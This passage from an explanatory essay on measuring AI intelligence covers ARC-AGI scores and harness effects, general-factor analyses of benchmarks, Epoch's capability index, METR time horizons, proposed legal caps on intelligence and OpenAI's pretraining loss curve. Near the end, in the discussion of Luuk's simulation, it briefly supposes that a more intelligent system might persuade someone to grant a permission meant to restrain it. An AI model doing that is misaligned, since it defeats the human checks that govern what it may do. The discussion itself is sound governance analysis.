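Towell's first objection uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no algorithm is best at every possible problem. He infers that the human mind suits the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few allies, and does badly on others. Chollet also used the theorem in a 2017 essay arguing against an intelligence explosion. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A commenter in a forum thread on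 the essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, pointed out that the theorem matters only if all data are equally likely, as they would be in a completely random universe. Our universe has regularities, so an algorithm could be better than people at nearly everything in it. By the same reasoning, the theorem doesn't show that people are bad at any real problem, so Towell needs actual examples.

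Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how thousands of its parts affect one another at once. Towell argues that people can consider only about seven things at a time. A person can write down 500 variables in a notebook, but still has to relate them to each other a few at a time, and will miss any pattern that appears only when all 500 are considered together. He concludes that external tools give people more storage but don't let them combine more things in a single thought.

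This is a good reply to the claim about tools, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold learns more efficiently than people, since AlphaFold trained on more than 100,000 experimentally determined protein structures. Chollet could also say that AlphaFold is an external tool, since people built it and use it. That is true, but its users can't follow how it reaches its answers. If a tool does all the reasoning and its user can only accept the result, it is odd to credit the user with the intelligence.

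Excluding speed and memory from intelligence is a choice of definition, and Chollet has not always excluded both. In 2019, he wrote that his definition covered memory. It left out speed, computation and energy, but he said researchers could add them for other purposes.

A measure of learning can reasonably leave out speed, but leaving it out doesn't limit what machines can do. Chollet's claim, like Deutsch's, could be true and machines could still outperform every human organisation through speed, memory and numbers.

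### What the tests ask

Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every enclosed space with red, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, and has two attempts to get it right. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

Chollet designed the puzzles so that test-takers would draw on roughly the same prior knowledge. The puzzles require only what he considers innate human knowledge, such as basic counting and geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They contain no words or cultural symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

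ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but needs longer reasoning, often with several rules that interact. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The foundation tried the second set on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every puzzle was solvable.

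A task can be solvable without being easy for everyone. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, discusses why only two to five people out of nine found the intended answer. A typical person would therefore score around 50 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 52.9 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or even the goal. The player has to experiment, work out what the goal is and then plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

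The score compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people needed on their first try. For each level it is:

score = (human moves / system's moves)²

If a person needed 10 moves to finish a level and the system takes 20, the system scores 25 per cent, the square of 10/20. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more, and a level the system doesn't finish scores zero. Using fewer moves than the person earns a little extra credit, which can make up for weaker levels, but the total can't exceed 100 per cent.

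An AI's score depends on which human it is compared with. The Decoder reported that at launch the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper of April 2026 instead uses roughly the middle player among those who finished the level, which is an easier standard.

### The scores and the harness gap

Progress on the grid puzzles came from new methods more than from bigger models. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the top score was 53.5 per cent, from systems that continued training on each puzzle's examples while solving it. Language models did badly until they could reason at length before answering, and in March 2026 the latest models still did poorly without that ability.

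Models reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 in less time. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In March 2026 every frontier model (the most capable then available) scored below 1 per cent.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
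| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the July score, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the two September scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 per cent by early December, the best result on the standard setup. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent on that setup and 97.5 per cent with an adapted harness.

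The two columns differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, a model carries only the notes it chooses to keep from one move to the next, like a person who forgets everything after each move except what they wrote on a notepad. The adapted harness also preserves the hidden reasoning behind earlier moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI drew attention to this in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on.

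The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models because they all play under the same conditions, but the adapted score better shows what a system can do. The gap between the two scores also counts against the idea that memory lies outside intelligence. The test, run by a foundation Chollet co-founded, is supposed to measure how efficiently a system learns, yet better memory alone raised the same model's score by 30 points. Either memory is part of what the test measures, or the test measures something other than intelligence.

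Other harnesses raise scores by including strategies that people worked out. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes one from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation keeps such results off its official leaderboard because they partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designers.

Its annual competition does allow specialised systems, and their scores show how much careful engineering can achieve. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses a freely available model and runs without internet access on at most four graphics processors. It scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes this to many design choices working together, not to any single one. Faisal reports that the winning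 ARC-AGI-2 entry scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

### What a full score shows

A full score on ARC-AGI-3 means that, overall, a system learned new games in about as many moves as the median first-time human player who finished them. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described the model's result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

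That understates Astra's performance in one way. The foundation says people can solve every game, but it required only that at least two of the ten people who tried a game finish it. Each participant got through about nine games in a session. Astra played all 55 games and solved nearly all of them, and there is no evidence that any one person could do the same.

In other ways, parity overstates the systems' ability. The test counts only moves, so a system can think for any length of time between them. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, or some $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players roughly $20 a game. The games are also small and well defined. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), called the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.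 The foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, on whether systems can come up with new ideas.

The score also can't show how far a system surpasses people, because it is capped at 100 per cent. R&D World reported that Astra, with the adapted harness, needed on average 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level than the median person. A successor that needed 80 per cent fewer would still score 100 per cent.

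Typical people are not near the supposed optimum, at least on this one measure. If the median player's number of moves were close to the fewest a newcomer could need, no system could have halved it. Chollet could reply that he had cleverer people in mind. The foundation records the fewest moves anyone made on each level at first sight, and estimates the fewest that a player who already understood the game would need. Comparing Astra with those two figures would be much more informative than comparing it with the median.

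He could also reply that moves are only part of the formula. They count towards experience, but nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge Astra already had from training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, it used the correct colour for each number even though the prompt didn't mention ARC or the colour code. The foundation suspects that such models had trained on large amounts of ARC data, perhaps including millions of computer-generated puzzles. If so, they resemble the third card player, which did well because it had little left to learn. A model can therefore get a full score on the test but a low one on Chollet's formula.

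A better test of Chollet's claim would limit what the machine knows in advance. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only about a thousand ARC puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data. People do much better on ARC-AGI-1, but they have a lifetime of experience seeing and handling objects, so the comparison is still unequal. Chollet's claim would look stronger if machines trained on so little data levelled off near human scores on harder puzzles, and it would be wrong if they went far past people.

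## Whether one number can rank AI systems

ARC is one of many benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Others consist of programming exercises, competition mathematics or doctoral-level science questions. When a developer calls its new model more intelligent than the last, it usually means that the model scores higher on a collection of benchmarks. The new model rarely improves equally on all of them and may do worse on a few, so the claim depends on how one combines the scores.

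Suppose system A scores 90 on programming and 40 on interpreting images, while system B scores 60 on both. A has the higher average, but if images count double, A's average drops to 57 and B leads. A system that scored 95 and 70 would beat both whatever the weights. One number therefore ranks systems well if the better system is usually better at everything, but it misleads if most systems differ the way A and B do.

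### Spearman's general factor

Psychologists faced this problem first. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single hidden variable, *g* for general intelligence, influenced all the scores.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. The table gives invented correlations for four tests.

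| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce such a table. Here one factor is enough. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. The loadings are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The four shares are 81, 64, 49 and 36 per cent, which average 57.5 per cent. Real tests never fit so neatly, but this average is realistic. A single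 factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human test scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

The percentage depends on the method. Principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis, also includes some of the variation specific to each test, and it gives 67 per cent for the same table.

Neither method shows what the factor is. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson pointed out that scores would also correlate if the mind had many small abilities and each test drew on a random selection of them. Any two tests would then share some abilities, and a general factor would appear even though there was no general ability.

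### The same factor in language models

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac ran this analysis in 2024 with 591 models in place of people and 12 benchmarks in place of mental tests. They grouped the benchmarks into four broad abilities. As Krakauer recounts, a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

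In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used factor analysis on the scores of 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.76 on it. On these benchmarks, a model that beats another on half the tests will probably beat it on the rest, so a single number loses fairly little information. Haznitrama and colleagues also use the result to criticise the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

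Krakauer thinks the factor is weakening. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half the entries were missing. For the 19 models with complete scores on five main benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Some of that is because later models are better at everything. When he subtracted each benchmark's average rise over time, the share fell to 77 per cent.

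He then compared models released close together. The share was 92 per cent for those from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent for those from the following six months. His explanation is that laboratories at first all trained bigger networks on more text, which raised every score together, but later began to specialise, building some models to reason at length, some for programming and some to use tools.

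The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a decline is weak. Each of those two groups contained only seven models, so one unusual model could shift the result. Scores on older benchmarks were also nearing the maximum by 2024, which lowers the correlations between them even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before. Krakauer found hints of a second factor among the reasoning models released after September 2024, but he had complete scores for only four of them and could not confirm it.

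He also argues that models trade one skill for another, but the pattern he found is not evidence of this. After he removed the general component, models that were relatively good at hard science questions were relatively poor at primary-school arithmetic. Removing what five benchmarks have in common makes the remainders correlate negatively anyway, at about −0.25 on average, because a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pattern might still show which skills go together.

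### Why the models' scores move together

If children aged five to fifteen took tests of running, reading and arithmetic, their scores would correlate because older children do better at all three, and the effect of age would look like a general ability. The obvious counterpart to age in language models is size. Models also have similar designs and learn from overlapping text, so they have more in common than people who grew up in different homes.

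Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested how much a model's size, meaning the number of adjustable values in its network, accounts for the correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that could be predicted from size. Size explains some of the common factor but far from all of it. The rest could be a real general skill, or it could come from better training data, which raises many scores at once and which size doesn't measure.

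Kearns also found that the number of factors depends on how the scores are scaled. With the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Scores can rise only slowly near zero or full marks, so Kearns stretched both ends of the scale. The dominant factor then split in two, accounting for 41 and 37 per cent of the shared variation, even before any adjustment for size. A general factor is a useful summary of which models do well, but researchers haven't found such a factor inside the models.

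### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing the best models as those models approach the maximum score. The research group Epoch AI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams. If some pupils sat both exams and did worse on one, that exam was probably harder, and the examiners can adjust everyone's marks. Epoch AI likewise uses models that took several benchmarks to estimate how hard those benchmarks are relative to each other.

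The formula, which Epoch AI took from educational testing, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, or its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* (alpha) is its slope. A model should score 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. A computer program estimates all three together using only the scores, not the models' release dates or how much computation they used.

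As an example, Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, with ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point increase in ECI corresponds to about twice the odds of success on WeirdML and about eight times the odds on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as an abstract number, and provides charts that convert it into expected scores.

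Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale was set by the freezing and boiling points of water. Ratios between scores therefore have no meaning, and GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score does not make it 15 per cent more capable. Gaps between scores can be compared only if every benchmark follows this S-shaped curve and depends on a single ability. A different curve would change the gaps between models but not their order.

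The index also has no score that marks human level. Epoch AI counts a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it, even if people find it easy. By the table, a person who scored 72 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML would have an ECI of 150 on one test and 140 on the other. The gap can be much wider in practice. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every frontier model scored below 1 per cent on games that people could finish, although models already beat most people at competition mathematics. A model that rises from 150 to 160 will probably get more answers right, but the rise can't show how far the model has gone beyond people.

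The index's formula sets no maximum. But Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, so the index can keep rising only if people keep writing benchmarks that the best models partly fail.

### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses people as the measuring stick. It asks what length of task, in skilled human working time, a model completes half the time, and calls the answer the model's time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure:

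1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, while researchers record how long each one takes them.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. Researchers fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take people one hour, 50 per cent of those that take four hours and 20 per cent of those that take sixteen. Its horizon is four hours. That is how long the tasks take people, and the model may need only minutes.

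Someone who wants reliable work should care about a higher success rate. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of one hour and a 99 per cent horizon of about two and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't report the 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99 per cent horizon to show a similar trend.

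Hours have a true zero, so "twice the horizon" means tasks that take people twice as long, but "twice the ECI" has no plain meaning.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models of March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

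Capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", in the words of their title. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the task set had few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of those were guesses, and the model had solved most of the available tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

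An AI system's measured ability depends on which tasks are used to test it. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The revised set was still small, with about 230 tasks from about 80 families, according to METR (2026). Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so the set provides less evidence than 230 unrelated tasks would.

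The estimated speed of progress seems more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. That error would leave the doubling time unchanged, because it would multiply every horizon by the same amount.

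The trend also comes from a kind of work that favours AI models. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Its November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

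In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' ECI scores into time horizons at 80 per cent success. These were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI reported for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from the conversion, since Naam did not use METR's own measurements. But one would expect a gap in this direction, because real work is messier than an automatically marked test.

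### When few people can do the task

If the trend continues for another year, horizons will be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. To time a single task of that length, METR would have to pay several experts for seven weeks each, and some of them would fail.

Leaving out failed attempts distorts the scale. METR sets a task's length as the average time of the people who succeed, or estimates it if nobody does. If only one programmer in a hundred can fix a certain fault, and does so in 20 hours, the task counts as 20 hours long. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A related bias could also affect the doubling time. If METR gives its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks get times that are too short, and the newest models look less capable than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

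The scale measures tasks in human hours, so it can't measure a task that even the best person can't do. For example, no one can say how many hours the Jacobian conjecture takes a human, because no human settled it. The time mathematicians spent trying gives only a minimum.

Adding up the hours of a group doesn't solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. Ten thousand people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 200 million hours over the ten years. Reaching that figure from 27 hours would take about 23 doublings, or seven years at the present rate. But nobody can give a task of that size to several groups and time them, and ten thousand people don't work like one person with 200 million hours.

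Measuring a task by how long it takes a human also mixes length with difficulty. Copying out a telephone directory by hand takes weeks but requires no insight. A gifted person can see the trick in a short proof in a minute when nobody else could find it at all. For problems beyond human ability, naming the problem a machine solved is more informative than inventing a number of hours for it.

### Strange intelligence

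In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the search for a single scale of intelligence is mistaken. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in many environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the countless possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable formula would give it a very different score.

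Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman strengths alongside failures that few people would share. For example, an image classifier that is almost always right may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On a single scale, this mistake would put the classifier far below a child. They compare it to an optical illusion, which fools nearly everyone, though nobody takes this as evidence that people lack intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ test score is weak evidence of a machine's other abilities, even if it is some evidence of a person's.

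Haznitrama and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had the full record, but several still scored near zero on the harder version with images because they struggled to use the information they were given. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the image came with a text description that added no new information.

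However, the two best of the ten models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with roughly the same versions of the tests as people did. This is slight evidence that models become more humanlike in this respect as they improve. Other models have since overtaken both, and the result could easily change because there were only eleven human participants.

The general factor is harder to reconcile with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. They say that a single scale loses a lot of information if abilities are only weakly correlated, but among language models the correlations are strong. They could reply that the benchmarks mostly cover work that students and professors value, and that the correlations would not hold across a wider range of tasks. METR's judgement tasks suggest this too. The most reasonable conclusion is that one number can rank language models against one another on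 the kinds of test they usually take, but not against a person.

An uneven profile doesn't rule out superintelligence either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably stay ahead at some things for as long as brains and machines have different designs. A different design will probably make machines better at some tasks than at others, but a machine could still outperform people at its weakest task. If a machine beat people at virtually everything, as the system that scored 95 and 70 did, it would rank first under every weighting, and the lack of a scale wouldn't matter.

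Others would replace intelligence with another quantity. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, point out that two systems can have the same average score even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other fails on trivial ones. They propose measuring generality, which is high when a system succeeds on easy tasks and then declines cleanly as tasks get harder. Generality can distinguish systems that have the same average, but it doesn't measure progress. By their formula, a system that solved everything up to difficulty 4 would be only one-eighth as general as one that solved everything up to difficulty 1, although it could do all the same tasks and many more.

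### A cap on intelligence

The lack of an agreed measure would matter a great deal if governments tried to limit intelligence by law. At The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley in early October 2026, several speakers said the world may need to limit how intelligent future systems can become. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that they gave few details, and the conference's rules prevented him from naming the speakers. He adds that no one can yet enforce such a limit and that the US government opposes the idea.

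A legal cap would need a number that a court could apply. ECI scores can change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks or scores, so a model could exceed the cap without any change to the model itself. Developers could also make a model look weaker by testing it with a poor harness, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests. In March 2026, no one could have said whether Claude Opus 4.6 met a legal limit of 24 hours on time horizons, because METR's interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

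Newton mentions other possibilities, such as limits on compute, on the number of copies a system may run, or on the use of advanced models in AI research. Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of intelligence. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a fixed limit on compute would allow models with nine times the effective compute after two years. Regulators could instead ban the release of any model that has a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Such a rule would require a good test of that ability, and it would also apply to a system that was mediocre at everything else.

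Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that governance should focus mostly on restricting what AI systems are allowed to do and know. He simulated an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, and defined its intelligence as the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. Raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.9 made a purely digital agent 8.6 times as fast. When some steps needed permission, the same increase made an agent only 2.8 times as fast. The simulation shows how requiring permission can slow even a very intelligent agent, but its agents can only choose from an existing list of hypotheses, and each test takes a fixed time. A more intelligent system might think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list, find a faster test or persuade someone to grant permission.

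## OpenAI's record of prediction error across model generations

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Measuring this loss requires only text the model hasn't seen, so people can compare successive models without writing ever harder benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, which lets anyone compare four years of model generations by the same measure.

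### Loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like", and the loss depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". The formula averages this over a text of *T* tokens:

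loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token, given the tokens before it)

Suppose the model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, their average, is 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, another name for the loss.

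Loss also measures how well a model compresses text. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a computer with the model can store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. The three tokens above would take 1, 2 and 3 bits. A model that predicts better fits the same text into a smaller file. This resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs that reproduce the observations. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team thought of pretraining as compression and relied on loss more than on benchmarks.

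### The scaling law

Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows. A common form of the law is:

*L* = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

*L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *α* (alpha) are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself. For example, no reader can be sure whether a novelist will call the dog Max or Rex. The rest of the loss, *L* − *E*, is error that a better model could avoid.

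If *α* is 0.05, a value used only for illustration, halving the avoidable part takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. This multiple depends heavily on *α*, and at 0.15 it is about a hundred.

| Compute | Avoidable loss if *α* = 0.05 | Avoidable loss if *α* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

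Both exponents have precedents in earlier papers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured an exponent of about 0.05 using a curve with no floor. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor and found exponents of 0.34 for network size and 0.28 for the amount of data. When a developer divides compute well between size and data, these combine to 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15.

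Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the floor for their mixture of text at 1.69, a perplexity of 5.4, by extending a curve well past their largest training run. The estimate is therefore for a family of models and is not a direct measurement of the text. The floor also depends on what text the model is given. A line of code is easier to predict from the whole program than from the current file alone.

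Better data and techniques let a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public data and each year's public techniques from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and newer techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because comparing loss would have given each model an advantage on text that resembles its own training data.

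More savings of this kind are probably possible. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The training cost roughly $500,000.

### What OpenAI published

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI's many techniques mostly harness the intelligence of a compressor trained on a very large body of data. He considers progress in training better compressors the key to understanding AI's advances. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure and to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He also thinks AI could help produce a burst of pretraining advances as early as 2027.

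His chart covers base models, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI tested them on a fixed sample of its own code held out of training. Private code is a sensible choice because a model is less likely to have memorised it from the web.

METR then fitted two straight lines to the 13 models on the chart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 14 per cent a year after it. At these rates, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

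Under standard scaling laws, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each fall is smaller than the last. For the loss to fall seven times as fast under these laws, the logarithm of effective compute must grow seven times as fast. If effective compute had been tripling each year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year, which is hard to believe. But if it had been growing only 1.4-fold a year, it would now have to grow elevenfold a year, which is close to the tenfold rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the field.

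Much depends on how slow OpenAI's pretraining progress was before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum contributor gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in much the same way. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

 

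GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025 and was larger than its successors, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. Part of the break therefore reflects which sizes of model OpenAI chose to release. If the rest is mostly catching up, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The rest could also come from AI's own contribution to the research, in which case the fast rate could last.

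The measurement could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If a passage carries a total surprise of 20, the loss per token is 0.8 when the passage is cut into 25 tokens and 1.0 when it is cut into 20 longer ones, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore hide some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

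Anthropic published its own curve in December. It also shows loss falling over time, but only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own text and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

### From loss to intelligence

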